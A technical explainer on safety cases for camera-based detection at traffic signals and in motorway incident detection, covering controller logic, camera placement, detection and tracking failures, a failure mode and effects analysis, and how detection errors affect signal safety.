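# Safety assurance for camera-based detection in road traffic management

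## What the cameras do, and what a safety case is

Camera-based detection in road traffic management uses software to analyse video of a road and report what is there, such as a car at a stop line, a person at a crossing, or a lorry stopped where traffic should be moving. Road authorities use these reports to control traffic signals and find incidents. Safety assurance is the work of showing, before anyone relies on the reports, that errors in them will not cause unacceptable harm.

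Late in the evening, a car on a side road stops at traffic signals at the junction with a main road. The main road has a green light, which it keeps until someone else needs a turn. A camera above the junction covers the stop line, and an engineer has drawn a detection zone on its image, an area within which the software reports vehicles or people. The software detects the car in the zone and sends a message, known as a call, to the controller, the computer in the roadside cabinet that runs the signals. A few seconds later, without anyone intervening, the controller turns the main road's signal yellow and then red, and gives the side road a green light.

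A van loses power and stops in the middle lane of a motorway. Software analysing video from a roadside camera detects the stopped vehicle and displays an alert in the control room. An operator checks the picture, finds the van and closes the lane. In this example, the software only prompts the operator to look and does not itself change anything on the road.

### How a call changes a signal

Some movements through a junction conflict, so a signal separates them into phases, each covering one or more movements that can run together. Each phase gets a green, then a yellow, then usually a brief all-red period, when every approach has red. The yellow and all-red together make up the clearance time, which lets people leave the junction before conflicting traffic gets green. The equivalent for pedestrians is the period after the walk sign ends. One complete run through the phases is a cycle.

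Under fixed-time control, all these periods have preset lengths and the cycle repeats whether or not anyone is there. The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, an older American guide, recommends it for downtown grids with closely spaced junctions and similar traffic every day. Fixed-time control uses no detectors, so detector faults cannot affect it, but it wastes green time on empty roads.

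Actuated control adds detection and keeps the rules fixed. The *Traffic Signal Program Handbook* (Balke, Sunkari and colleagues, 2023), a guide for American signal agencies, describes a phase that starts in response to a call and runs for at least a minimum green. After that, the green depends on a short countdown, the passage time, which starts whenever the detection zone empties and resets when another vehicle enters. The handbook gives a typical value of 1.6 seconds for a 40-foot zone on a 30 mph road. If the countdown runs out, the controller changes the signal to yellow. If vehicles keep arriving while someone waits on a conflicting phase, a maximum green eventually ends the green. That maximum also limits how long a broken detector that constantly reports traffic can keep others waiting.

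Where every approach has detectors, the controller can skip any phase that has no call. This saves a lot of time, but a driver the software misses may not get a green light. Engineers can guard against that with recall, a setting that serves a movement in every cycle whether or not anyone is detected. Many junctions use recall on the main road and detection on the side roads.

An engineer can set the controller's memory to hold a call after the vehicle has left the zone, or to let the call lapse. At stop lines the usual choice is to let it lapse, so that a car that has already turned right on red does not trigger an unnecessary green. But the controller cannot distinguish a car that has driven off from one that the software has lost, so the software has to keep detecting a car for as long as it waits.

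Pedestrians mostly place their own calls for a walk signal by pressing a button. Software can place the call for them when it detects someone standing where people wait to cross, though Balke and colleagues note that some of these calls are for people who don't intend to cross.

Adaptive control recalculates signal timings from measured traffic. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015) describes a basic structure shared by these systems, which otherwise vary a lot: detectors collect data, software calculates timings, and the system applies the next settings. The Federal Highway Administration says this loop repeats every few minutes. Some systems send new settings to the local controller, which continues to answer calls as before. Others override the controller by holding or ending a green or by controlling which calls reach it. Traffic-responsive control, an older method, only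 chooses among plans that an engineer has already prepared. This difference matters for assurance because an engineer can review every stored plan in advance, but can review only the method and the limits on it when control is adaptive.

Two protections operate after detection. According to the National Academies, a command to end a green early cannot shorten the clearance time. A conflict monitor, separate from the timing logic, also checks the voltages on the signal circuits and forces the junction into a safe state, usually flashing red on all sides, if conflicting greens appear. A false call should therefore never produce two conflicting greens. However, the monitor does not check whether a call was true, and the controller will act on a false call in any way its settings permit.

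### From alert to closed lane

Automatic incident detection (AID) software finds stopped vehicles, wrong-way driving, pedestrians, debris or smoke and alerts control-room operators. According to *Road Network Operations & Intelligent Transport Systems*, a guide for practitioners from the World Road Association (PIARC), the software first finds a pattern that may be an incident. The operator then checks it, on camera or against reports from police and emergency services, and starts the response.

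On a motorway with a signal above each lane, the typical response to a blocked lane is to show a closed sign over it, lower the speed limit on the approach, put a message on the roadside signs and send a patrol or recovery vehicle. The lane reopens once someone confirms it is clear.

Traffic managers automate detection to save time. Software can cover more video streams than an operator can watch, and often finds an incident within seconds. PIARC repeats an unsourced estimate that each minute saved in detecting, verifying and clearing an incident saves another five in recovery.

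Some motorways open the hard shoulder as a traffic lane at busy times. PIARC regards automatic incident detection (AID) as necessary there, because a vehicle that breaks down on the shoulder is then standing in live traffic. The lane may be closed automatically or under manual supervision. If closure is automatic, a detection that would elsewhere only show the operator a camera image closes the lane without the operator's decision.

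### Why cameras, and on what scale

The traditional vehicle detector is the inductive loop, a coil of wire in a slot in the road surface. It responds to the metal of a vehicle above it. Balke and colleagues list it as insensitive to rain, fog and snow, and as possibly the most accurate of the common technologies for counting. Its drawbacks come from being in the road. Installing or repairing a loop means closing a lane, bad installation shortens the life of the pavement, traffic and temperature strain the wire, and a single location usually needs several loops.

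One camera covers several lanes. An engineer can redraw its detection zones on a screen, and a longer zone costs almost nothing extra. On motorways, a camera also covers hard shoulders and refuge areas, whatever their surface, and the operator can check an alert by looking at the same picture. Many authorities already own cameras.

These advantages concern cost and coverage. The case for cameras is weaker on accuracy, because bad weather, shadows, dusk and a dirty lens all degrade detection. The maintenance advantage is also limited, since cleaning a camera mounted over the carriageway requires a lane closure too. PIARC warns that authorities have probably positioned their older cameras for surveillance and will need to reposition them before detection works well.

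That warning is relevant to Dubai, whose Roads and Transport Authority is connecting every traffic signal in the emirate to one control centre. The authority plans to have software use existing cameras and traffic systems to predict congestion and adjust signal timings, and it expects to complete the connections by early 2027, according to Gulf News' *All traffic signals to be linked to Al Barsha control centre*. Khaleej Times' *AI-powered traffic lights in Dubai expected to cut congestion* (2026) reported in November that one of the authority's executives, Ahmed Bahrozyan, forecast that congestion would fall by at least 10 per cent. He added that other projects would also help, so it will be hard to tell how much of any fall is due to the signals.

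India's plans are larger. Mint's *Government plans ₹6,000 crore highway surveillance network by 2029* cites two unnamed officials on a scheme to cover almost 50,000 km of national highways and expressways by 2029, with cameras every one to two kilometres and video incident detection. Contracts were in place for about 8 billion of the 60 billion rupees (₹6,000 crore). The ministry did not answer the newspaper's questions, and the 2029 date is best read as an intention. The part around Delhi is firmer because the highway authority announced it in its own name. It covers 1,205 km, of which 408 km will get a complete system and 797 km will get video incident detection added to an existing one, according to ThePrint's *NHAI plans ATMS infra deployment on National Highways in Delhi-NCR region* (2026).

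Near Delhi, more than 110 cameras, placed at one-kilometre intervals, already cover 56 km of the Dwarka Expressway and an adjoining highway. Software alerts the authorities to stalled vehicles and accidents, and a control centre sends out ambulances and patrols, according to The Tribune's *AI-driven traffic management system to boost safety on Dwarka Expressway*.

### Inform, prompt, act

The same camera and software can serve purposes that need very different amounts of proof. It helps to sort them by what happens after a detection.

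A detection informs when it goes into a record that people consult later, such as the vehicle counts an engineer uses to revise next year's signal timings. Wrong counts may lead to poor timings, but the engineer has time to consider the counts before they affect traffic.

A detection serves as a prompt when it leads a person to decide something immediately, as a motorway alert does. Hanoi's traffic police work in a similar way at signals. Officers follow live camera feeds, with software that helps to identify congestion early, and then adjust the signals, reroute vehicles or send colleagues to the spot, as Việt Nam News' *Hà Nội turns to AI and data to tackle traffic congestion* describes. The officer or operator is only a partial safeguard against bad detection, though people often treat them as a general one. They can reject a false alert, but they have nothing to check when the system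 fails to send one.

In some systems, road equipment responds to a detection without a person making a decision. Engineers have used actuated signals, which work this way, for decades. Newer systems control more than one green at a time. At 62 junctions in Beijing's Chaoyang district, software uses roadside video, navigation data and road-network data to calculate signal timings, then sends them directly to the signals. Police officers used to watch the trouble spots at rush hour and adjust the signals by hand when necessary, according to Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026).

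The boundaries can shift in practice. If an operator accepts every alert without looking at the picture, a system meant to prompt the operator is in effect acting automatically after a short delay. An authority should classify a use by what its staff and equipment actually do, even if the written procedure says otherwise.

### Hazards, risks and the safety case

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. For a motorway detection system, one hazard is a vehicle stopped in a live lane without the control room knowing. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Both differ from a detection error. If the software misses a car on a side road that has recall, that is an error but hardly a hazard, because the signal turns green anyway. The same miss at a junction without recall can leave a driver at a red light that does not change, and some drivers will eventually go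 through it.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "missed calls at this junction will not leave side-road drivers waiting longer than three minutes". Evidence is material that bears on the claim, such as test records, controller settings and fault logs. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, it might be that the software detects nearly every waiting vehicle, that the controller serves the side road at least every three minutes if detection fails, and that the failure will be noticed.

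Safety cases often lack an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. For example, the test records may be sound but come entirely from dry days in June, while the claim covers the whole year. The records are good evidence of performance on those days, and the claim may be true, but there is no argument for why the results would hold for the rest of the year. A safety case therefore has to state its operating conditions, meaning the range of light, weather, traffic, camera position and road layout for which it claims a given performance.

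The National Academies recommend that agencies first verify that a new signal system meets its written requirements and then validate that it serves the needs behind them. Both steps are worth doing, but a system can pass these acceptance tests and still have no safety case if nobody wrote a requirement for what should happen when the camera is wrong.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how directly detection affects traffic control and how much harm an error can do. When detection acts directly, its errors reach the controller without anyone checking them. The worse an outcome is, the rarer it must be, and the more testing it takes to show that it is rare enough. For counts used in a yearly review, a spot check against a manual count may be enough. A camera that requests a green light for a side road needs tests in the conditions it will meet and a fallback, the mode of operation used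 when detection has failed or may have failed. If the software also decides how long pedestrians get to finish crossing, an error can cut the time that protects them, so the evidence must be stronger still.

A camera that only alerts an operator can have more serious failures than one that controls a signal directly. If a camera holds a green light for two more seconds when nobody needs it, it usually delays other road users by only two seconds. A stopped-vehicle alert only prompts an operator, but if the system misses a vehicle on a fast road with no hard shoulder, the occupants can be left in a live lane in the dark. The alert therefore needs more proof than the signal extension.

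## From camera image to call or alert, and how each step fails

The side-road and motorway cameras in the opening examples feed almost the same chain of steps. Each camera produces a stream of still images, or frames. Software finds the vehicles and people in each frame, matches them from one frame to the next, compares their positions with a detection zone, waits as long as a timer requires, and sends a call or an alert. Later steps can filter out some earlier mistakes, but they cannot recover a vehicle that never appeared in the image.

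### Capturing the image

The camera turns light from the road into a grid of pixels, up to about 30 times a second. The result depends on the camera's position, resolution, frame rate, exposure and compression. Cameras bought for another purpose can have very low resolution. In *A Vision-Based Analysis of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2026), 770 of 910 traffic cameras produced images of 352 by 240 pixels. Perspective makes this worse, because a car 40 pixels wide near the camera is only 10 pixels wide at four times the distance.

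The higher the camera, the less road a vehicle hides from it. A lorry hides the road behind it up to the point where a line from the lens over its roof meets the road. If the camera is at height H, the lorry has height h and its far end is at distance d, the hidden stretch is d × h ÷ (H − h). A lorry 4 metres high with its far end 50 metres away hides about 33 metres of road from a camera at 10 metres, and 67 metres from a camera at 7 metres.

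*Intersection Video Detection Field Handbook* (Middleton, Bonneson and colleagues, 2010), a guide for Texas, recommends mounting cameras at least 24 feet (7.3 metres) high, which also keeps the lens above some of the dirt and spray. The minimum height increases with the camera's distance to the side of the approach. For an approach with two lanes and no left-turn lane, it is 24 feet if the camera is over the centre and 44 feet if it is 55 feet to one side. Above about 35 feet, however, errors tend to increase again because the pole sways, unless it is unusually stiff.

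The handbook also limits the farthest detection zone to ten times the camera's height. For tunnels, PIARC's *Video Automatic Incident Detection (VAID)* gives the manufacturers' limit as twenty times the height, so a camera 5 metres up covers about 100 metres. At that range the line of sight meets the road at less than three degrees, and even a car hides a long stretch of road behind it. PIARC suggests a camera every 50 to 80 metres, so that neighbouring cameras can cover the area of one that fails.

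Middleton and colleagues recommend aiming the camera so that the horizon is out of the picture, because low sun and bright sky cause glare, and so that the approach fills nearly the whole width of the image at the stop line. Where left-turning traffic has its own phase, they recommend placing the camera at the far left corner of the junction. If the camera is on the right, the image of a tall lorry going straight ahead can extend into the left-turn lane and place a call for a green that nobody needs. A tall turning lorry can also place a false call for the straight-ahead lanes when the camera is on the left, but those lanes usually have traffic waiting anyway.

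All of this depends on the camera staying where the engineer pointed it. If an operator turns a steerable camera to look at a crash and forgets to turn it back, every detection zone covers the wrong part of the road.

### Finding vehicles and people in a frame

Older software uses background subtraction. It stores an image of the empty road, compares each new frame with it, and treats the pixels that differ as a possible vehicle. *Evaluation of Video Detection Systems and Development of Application Guidelines* (Hu, Tian and Bebis, 2010) describes products used in Nevada that searched images for vehicle edges and shadows by day and switched at night to headlights and the road they light up.

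The important setting is how quickly the stored background adapts. If it adapts quickly, a stopped car soon becomes part of the background and is no longer detected, but if it adapts slowly, a passing cloud can register as a vehicle. *Comparison of Two Methods for Stationary Incident Detection Based on Background Image* (2025) uses both a fast background and a slow one. Subtracting one from the other leaves only objects that have recently stopped.

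Most newer systems use a neural network, software that learns from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. For each frame, the network outputs a list of boxes, each with a class such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A shadow no longer counts as a vehicle merely because it changed some pixels. The score can be read as a probability only if someone has checked that, for example, boxes scored 0.8 are right about four times in five.

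The software discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold. Raising the threshold removes false detections but also some real ones. Suppose a cyclist in dark clothes scores 0.45 and a headlight reflection scores 0.50. No threshold will keep the cyclist and reject the reflection, so the engineer has to choose which error to accept or find another way to separate them.

One way to reduce false detections is to require a detection to last for several frames. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (Zimmer et al., 2025) detects crashes on a German motorway with a threshold of 0.8 and also requires the detection to last for three consecutive frames. This removes brief reflections, but not those that persist.

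*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) shows how severe the trade-off between missed events and false alarms can be. It tested general detectors of unusual events in surveillance video, a harder task than detecting vehicles. With the threshold low enough to catch 90 per cent of the abnormal frames, the median result was about 32,000 false detections an hour, from video with 36,000 frames an hour.

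### Following a vehicle from frame to frame

Tracking links the boxes across successive frames and gives each vehicle a number that it should keep while it is in view. *An application of a deep learning algorithm for automatic detection* (Lee and Shin, 2019) describes a Korean tunnel system that uses a common method. The software predicts where each box will be next, then measures how well each new box overlaps the prediction by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. The best match keeps the number. If no pair reaches 0.3, the software treats the old vehicle as gone and the new box as a new vehicle.

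Frame rate needs close attention because vehicles move further between frames when it is low. A car at 100 km/h moves 0.9 metres between frames at 30 frames a second, but 5.6 metres, more than its own length, at 5 frames a second. Skipping frames can save money by letting one computer handle more cameras, but Lee and Shin could skip frames only up to an interval of six before tracking broke down. *Edge-AI Perception Node for Cooperative Road-Safety Enforcement and Connected-Vehicle Integration* (2026) reports that, in six clips of Indian traffic, detection of violations such as wrong-way driving improved steadily with frame rate and became fully consistent only at 30 frames a second.

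Tracking can continue through a short gap, such as when a lorry passes in front of the vehicle. After a longer gap, the system may give the vehicle a new number. This matters for a broken-down van because the new number restarts the timer used to decide whether the van has stopped.

### Zones and timers

The next step uses positions in the image to report whether each detection zone is occupied. Each zone has to cover the intended stretch of road, so Middleton and colleagues have the crew measure the distance along the road with a wheel and place a traffic cone at the far edge before anyone draws the zone on the screen. Their stop-line zones extend 80 to 100 feet back from the line.

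At night, older systems that look for headlights respond to the beam before the car arrives. Grenard, Bullock and Tarko (2001), in *Evaluation of Selected Video Detection Systems at Signalized Intersections*, found that the average effective length of a detection zone at a junction in Indiana grew from 23.7 feet by day to 67.7 feet at night. They also found that when a driver crept past the stop line, the headlights left the zone and the call ended while the car was still waiting. Extending the zone beyond the line prevents this but may pick up pedestrians and turning vehicles. Better street lighting helps without that side effect.

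A timer then checks that a detection has lasted long enough to count. At signals the required delay is short. Middleton and colleagues describe agencies that set a few seconds on side-road zones so that headlights sweeping across the zone, or a tall vehicle passing on the main road, do not place a call. The delay also makes real calls arrive a few seconds later, and a faint detection that flickers on and off may never last long enough to count.

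To detect incidents, the software first needs a definition of "stopped". Lee and Shin compare a car's box with its box at the previous check, 2.4 seconds earlier, and call the car stopped if the overlap is at least 0.9. For a box of length L that has shifted lengthways by x, the overlap is (L − x) ÷ (L + x), so the test allows a shift of only L ÷ 19, or about 24 centimetres for a 4.5-metre car. This limit is so strict that a shaking camera can make a stationary car appear to move. For wrong-way driving, they measure the overlap only along the road and require it to fall below 0.75 while the car moves against the traffic, which means the car must have moved more than a seventh of its length.

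The software also needs a threshold for how long a vehicle must stay still before it counts as stopped. *UAV-Based Intelligent Traffic Surveillance System* (2025), which analyses video from drones, counts a vehicle as stationary after more than 10 seconds at close to zero speed. In stop-and-go motorway traffic, a 10-second timer reports vehicles in an ordinary queue as breakdowns. A 60-second timer gives most of the queue time to move on, but it delays the alert for a real breakdown by 50 seconds. In a lane carrying 1,200 vehicles an hour, about three vehicles reach a broken-down vehicle in the first 10 seconds and 20 in the first minute.

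Most vehicles that stop have not broken down. Over 128 days, the software used by Zimmer and colleagues logged 3,748 vehicles standing in a driving lane and 120 breakdowns. A supplier can suppress alerts while the surrounding traffic is slow, but a van that breaks down in a queue may then go unreported until the queue clears. PIARC highlights detection time as an important influence on both accuracy and false alerts, and says that tuning a tunnel system can take several months of live operation. It also advises authorities to detect only the types of event they need to, since each type produces its own false alerts.

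Some timers count frames instead of seconds. *Comparison of Two Methods* defines a vehicle as stopped after 50 frames and parked after 150. At 25 frames a second those limits are 2 and 6 seconds, but at 5 frames a second they become 10 and 30. A network problem that lowers the frame rate can therefore lengthen these safety limits even though no one has changed the settings.

### Reaching the controller or the control room

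The output to a signal controller usually imitates that of an inductive loop, with an on or off signal for each zone. The controller receives no picture or confidence score, so doubtful and certain detections have the same effect. A control room typically receives the type of event, its location and a video clip. PIARC describes newer tunnel systems that analyse the video in or near the camera and send a clip only when they detect something. This saves network capacity, but operators cannot then tell a quiet road from a failed camera unless the equipment also reports regularly that it is working.

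Processing delay matters more for some uses than for others. In the trial described in *Towards Intelligent Traffic Signaling in Dhaka City* (2025), processing took up to about 8 seconds, which is tolerable when software is planning the next signal cycle. But at an actuated signal with a passage time of 1.6 seconds, the green could end long before the controller received the detection of an approaching car.

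Frozen video is worse than slow video because the software may keep analysing the last frame as if it were live. It would then miss anyone who enters a zone that was empty when the picture froze, or keep detecting a car that has since left.

### The four call errors and their causes

Medina, Benekohal and Chitturi (2009), in *Evaluation of Video Detection Systems Volume 4*, sort detection errors at signals into four kinds. A false call occurs when no vehicle is in the zone, and a missed call occurs when a vehicle is there but the system places no call. A stuck-on call persists after the vehicle has left, and a dropped call ends while the vehicle is still waiting. The last two need a time limit because no camera responds at the exact moment a car crosses a line. Medina et al. allowed 10 seconds for a stuck-on call and 5 seconds for a dropped one. Tests with different limits can produce different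 error rates for the same equipment.

A study at a junction in Rantoul, Illinois, tested three products mounted side by side and checked each suspected error on video. On wet nights, headlights reflected off the road into the neighbouring lane and caused false calls there. Dropped calls were rare and also occurred mostly on rainy nights. Tall vehicles turning from the middle lane covered part of the next lane's zone in the image, and a single lorry could cause several false calls as the detection switched on and off. Snow caused many false calls but had little effect on the other three types of error.

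In light fog, drivers switched on their headlights, which lit up neighbouring lanes near the stop line and added false calls. Farther back, two of the products missed fewer vehicles than in clear weather, probably because the headlights stood out against the pale road.

Other failures come from how the software uses the image. The shadow of a tree or lorry can cause a false call, and the software may miss a dark car inside a shadow. Wind shakes the camera, so that a white lane marking moves into the zone and registers as a vehicle, which is why Middleton and colleagues keep the edges of zones away from markings. Snow or dirt on the lens can hide waiting cars. Low sun washes out part of the picture. In *Performance Evaluation of Different Detection Technologies for Signalized Intersections in Minnesota*, Grossman, Jiao and colleagues (2024) found that glare made detections early or late. The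 signal operators they interviewed blamed wind, snow and rain for most failures.

Vehicles that hide other vehicles matter less at a stop line than on a motorway. If a lorry at a stop line hides the car behind it, the count is wrong, but the lorry has already placed the call. Hu and colleagues therefore did not count such cases as missed detections. On a motorway, the hidden car may be the one that has broken down, and the system could fail to raise an alert.

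The products tested in Illinois, Nevada and Indiana are old, and a modern neural network should cope better with shadows and reflections, so the rates measured in those tests are a poor guide to a product bought today. Each cause of failure is still worth checking, because better software cannot reveal a car behind a lorry or restore a picture lost to fog.

### Rare road users and unfamiliar scenes

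A neural network performs worst on whatever its training examples lacked. Lee and Shin's 45 training videos contained 427,554 labelled instances of cars, 44,862 of people and 857 of fire. All the fire instances came from two videos, according to their follow-up paper, *Self-enhancement of automatic tunnel accident detection (TAD) on CCTV by AI deep-learning* (Lee and Shin, 2019). In a working tunnel, the software reported tail lights and sunlight as fire, and dark parts of cars as people.

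The researchers collected these mistakes, labelled them as false and retrained the network, after which false fire detections fell from as many as 120 a day to no more than two. The method works for false detections because the system records them. The system has no record of a person it missed, so that case can be added to the training set only if someone watches the video or reports what happened.

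Pedestrians and cyclists are harder to detect than cars, even when they are common. The National Academies' *Leveraging Existing Traffic Signal Assets to Obtain Quality Traffic Counts* (2025) lists the reasons: they are smaller, dark clothing reflects little light, they move less predictably and in groups, and many cameras point at the traffic lanes and show only part of the crossing. Wheelchair users, horse riders and people lying in the road are even rarer in training data, and some categories may be missing altogether. The New York study trained its software on bicycles, cars, motorcycles, buses and trucks. That list suited a study of traffic volumes, but software limited to it cannot report a pedestrian.

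Average accuracy hides this weakness. If one road user in a thousand uses a wheelchair, a detector that misses all of them can still be 99.9 per cent accurate.

Unfamiliar places cause a similar problem. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* tested its surveillance detectors on video from a collection other than the one used to calibrate them, and they did no better than chance. A vehicle detector should lose less accuracy, because vehicles look more alike from place to place than "unusual events" do. Even so, a good result at one junction is weak evidence about another with a different camera angle and different traffic. Larger models with broader training may reduce this loss, but they make other errors. *Zero-Shot Traffic Accident Detection via a Coarse-to-Fine VLM-Tracking Pipeline* (2026) combines a vehicle detector with a large model that handles images and text. The detector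 often missed vehicles in compressed night-time video, and the large model sometimes reported a second vehicle in a crash that involved only one.

### A failure mode and effects analysis

In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers identify how each step of a system could fail, what would cause the failure and what its effect would be. The table below also shows whether the software could detect the failure without help. A real junction or tunnel will need additional rows for its own conditions.

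| Step | Failure | Cause | Effect on output | Can the software detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image capture | Part of the road hidden | Tall vehicle, tree growth, new sign | Missed calls or alerts | Rarely: a hidden lane can look like an empty one |
| Image capture | Contrast lost | Dense fog, smoke, low sun | Missed calls, or constant calls if the product has that safeguard | Often, by measuring contrast |
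| Image capture | Lens covered | Snow, dirt, spider's web | Missed or stuck-on calls | Usually if sudden, less reliably if gradual |
| Image capture | Camera moved | Wind, impact, operator re-aiming it | False and missed calls, often in the wrong lane | Sometimes, by comparison with a stored view |
| Image capture | Video frozen | Camera or network fault | No new calls, or one stuck on | Yes, if it checks that new frames keep arriving and changing |
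| Object detection | Person or vehicle missed | Small, dark or unfamiliar object; threshold too high | Missed or dropped call, missed alert | No |
| Object detection | Object reported that is not there | Reflection, shadow, tail light taken for fire; threshold too low | False call or alert | Partly, by requiring several frames |
| Tracking | Vehicle gets a new number | Long occlusion, low frame rate | Stop timer restarts; alert late or absent | Rarely |
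| Zone mapping | Zone covers the wrong road area | Drawing error, changed lane layout | False, missed or dropped calls | No: a person must compare zone and road |
| Timer | Too short for the traffic | Poor setting, stop-and-go queue | False alerts | No, though a surge of alerts is a clue |
| Timer | Too long | Poor setting, fall in frame rate | Late alert | Only the fall in frame rate |
| Output | Message late or lost | Network delay, power failure | Late or missed call or alert | Yes, if the receiver expects a regular signal |

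Even the more promising entries in the last column need proof. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) tested a method for detecting a covered lens and recorded no false alarms in about nine hours of ordinary video. Statistically, that result rules out only rates above about eight false alarms per camera per day.

### When every camera fails at once

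A table of this kind treats failures one at a time, which is misleading when a single event disables several pieces of equipment together (a common-cause failure). If two cameras each miss one vehicle in 100 and fail independently, both will miss the same vehicle only once in 10,000. But if dense fog hides the road from both cameras for 0.5 per cent of the time, they miss every vehicle during those periods, and the share of vehicles that both miss rises to about 51 in 10,000. Fog causes nearly all of these misses, so adding a third camera would hardly reduce them.

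Medina and colleagues found that dense fog affected all three products at Rantoul during a little over four hours of fog spread over four days. One product placed constant calls in every zone for more than three-quarters of that time, and another did so at the stop line for about 35 minutes. Both were designed to do this when the image lost contrast, because a constant call wastes green time but ensures that waiting vehicles are served. The third continued in its normal mode and missed about one in seven vehicles in one lane. Using products from different manufacturers changed how the equipment failed, but none of it worked normally in the fog.

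Fog is one of several causes that can make many cameras fail together. Low sun affects every camera that faces the same way, a power cut or network fault can take every camera at a junction offline, and a faulty software update can reach every site overnight. Cameras that run the same neural network are likely to miss the same unfamiliar object from every angle. PIARC recommends closely spaced cameras in tunnels. This protects against the loss of one camera but not against smoke, which may block the view of several when the control room most needs to find people.

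A different kind of sensor can keep working when poor visibility impairs a camera. Inductive loops do not depend on visibility, and PIARC describes radar as working in all the environmental conditions found in a tunnel. But in *A Systematic Evaluation of Infrastructure-Based Radar System for Highway Traffic Monitoring* (2026), a roadside radar missed more than two-fifths of the vehicles in a frame-by-frame comparison, and reflections between vehicles in dense traffic could make it report "ghost" vehicles. Large vehicles also hid others from the radar, as they do from a camera. Pairing radar with a camera therefore helps in fog, but much less when a lorry hides a stopped car from both, particularly if the two are mounted on the same pole.

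## What a wrong detection can cause at a traffic signal

At a junction, a wrong detection affects road users only through the controller, which applies fixed rules to every call. Those rules make some kinds of harm impossible. Which other kinds can occur depends on what the engineer uses the detector for.

### What the controller does whatever the camera reports

The minimum green is typically 10 to 15 seconds for through traffic on a fast main road and 2 to 10 seconds on a minor street, according to the National Academies. A green that ends sooner than drivers expect can lead to rear-end crashes, and a sensible minimum guards against this even if the software detects no vehicles. The minimum matters more where the only detector is some way back from the stop line, because a car that has passed the detector can no longer place a call. The green then has to last long enough to clear the cars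 between the detector and the stop line, which takes about 3 seconds plus 2 seconds for each waiting car, or 15 seconds for six cars.

Engineers calculate the length of the yellow light so that a driver can always either stop or get through. A driver travelling at speed V, with reaction time t and braking rate a, needs a distance of Vt + V² ÷ 2a to stop. The minimum yellow is the time a car takes to cover that distance at speed V, which is t + V ÷ 2a. With a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 10 feet per second per second, this is 4.3 seconds at 45 mph on a level road.

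A detector call cannot shorten the yellow or all-red time. *Steady (Stop-And-Go) Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), from California's transport department, Caltrans, states that within one timing plan the yellow may not vary from cycle to cycle, and the all-red may not be shortened or omitted, except in some left-turn sequences. According to the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), well-timed yellows reduce red-light running by 36 to 50 per cent and injury crashes by 12 per cent.

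The controller also stores which phases may run together and in what order. A call is only a request for a turn in that order, so a false call cannot by itself produce two conflicting greens. When a green ends, the controller moves to the next phase in the sequence that has a call, as FHWA explains. Even if the software reported a vehicle in every lane at once, the controller would serve conflicting phases one after another, with full clearance time between them.

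Conflicting greens require a different fault, such as a malfunctioning controller or crossed wiring, and the conflict monitor is there to guard against such faults. The *CMU-212 Cabinet Monitor Unit Operations Manual* describes a monitor that compares the active signal circuits with a list of compatible ones on its own program card. The field test in the City of Toronto's *Conflict Monitor Check Procedure* (2012) needs no vehicles or detectors. Technicians check that the monitor triggers in response to a displayed signal pattern while a police officer directs traffic.

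Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026) requires all greens except certain single green arrows to be dark when the monitor sets the signals flashing. The junction keeps flashing until a technician repairs it, according to Jefferson County's *Is it possible for two conflicting directions of traffic*. The county adds that the monitor cannot detect when a collision or strong wind has twisted a signal head so that its green faces the wrong road, because every voltage in the cabinet remains correct.

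A sequence can also be dangerous without any conflicting greens. A driver waiting in the middle of a junction to turn left across oncoming traffic may see their signal turn yellow and assume that the oncoming signal has changed too, when it is still green. Engineers call this a yellow trap. It can occur when the side road has no call and the controller goes directly from the two main-road greens to a left-turn phase for one direction. A missed call on the side road and a false call in the left-turn lane could together cause it. Two correct detections could also cause it, so the remedy is a controller setting that prohibits the sequence. *Systems and Methods for Detecting Yellow Trap Sequences*, an American patent, proposes adding a check for the sequence to the monitor.

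### Calling a phase and extending a green

When the software misses a car on a side road without recall, nothing in the controller limits the driver's wait. The main road's maximum green starts counting down only when a conflicting phase has a call, so without one the main road can stay green indefinitely. A driver who gives up and goes through the red meets main-road drivers who have no reason to expect a car from the side road.

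Medina and colleagues say the likely safety effect of both missed and dropped calls is red-light running. They inferred this because the cameras they tested did not control the signals, so they could not observe how often drivers run the red when they are not given a green.

False and stuck-on calls mostly reduce efficiency, but a false call on a side road is also a safety risk because it stops traffic on the main road. In snow, more than half of the calls from the three products were false. If a side road has 20 real calls an hour and another 20 are false, the main road may have to stop 40 times an hour instead of 20. At each extra stop, drivers could misjudge the yellow on a slippery road.

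A wrong detection does less harm when the software is extending a green. On a slow road, it is annoying but seldom dangerous. If the software loses a moving queue, the passage time runs out and the green ends too early, but the remaining drivers still get a full yellow and wait for another cycle. A stuck-on call can hold up waiting traffic only until the maximum green runs out. The National Academies give 20 to 40 seconds as a typical maximum for a minor street, so if the queue there needs 12 seconds, a stuck-on call could hold everyone else for up to 28 seconds longer than necessary.

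### Protecting fast vehicles from a badly timed yellow

On a fast road, the moment when the green ends also affects the risk of a crash. The yellow calculation assumes one reaction time and one braking rate, but drivers vary in both. On part of the approach, known as the dilemma zone or indecision zone, some drivers would stop at a yellow and others would continue. If two cars are there when the signal turns yellow, the first may brake while the second keeps going and hits it. A driver who continues may also reach the junction too late and meet crossing traffic.

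Engineers therefore place detection zones well before the stop line and have the controller hold the green until approaching vehicles have left the dilemma zone. Caltrans' *Design Features of Traffic Control Signals* (2026) describes this arrangement as typical for isolated signals on fast rural roads. If the software misses a car, the controller may start the yellow while that car is in the dilemma zone. The yellow still lasts as long as it should, so the conflict monitor detects no fault.

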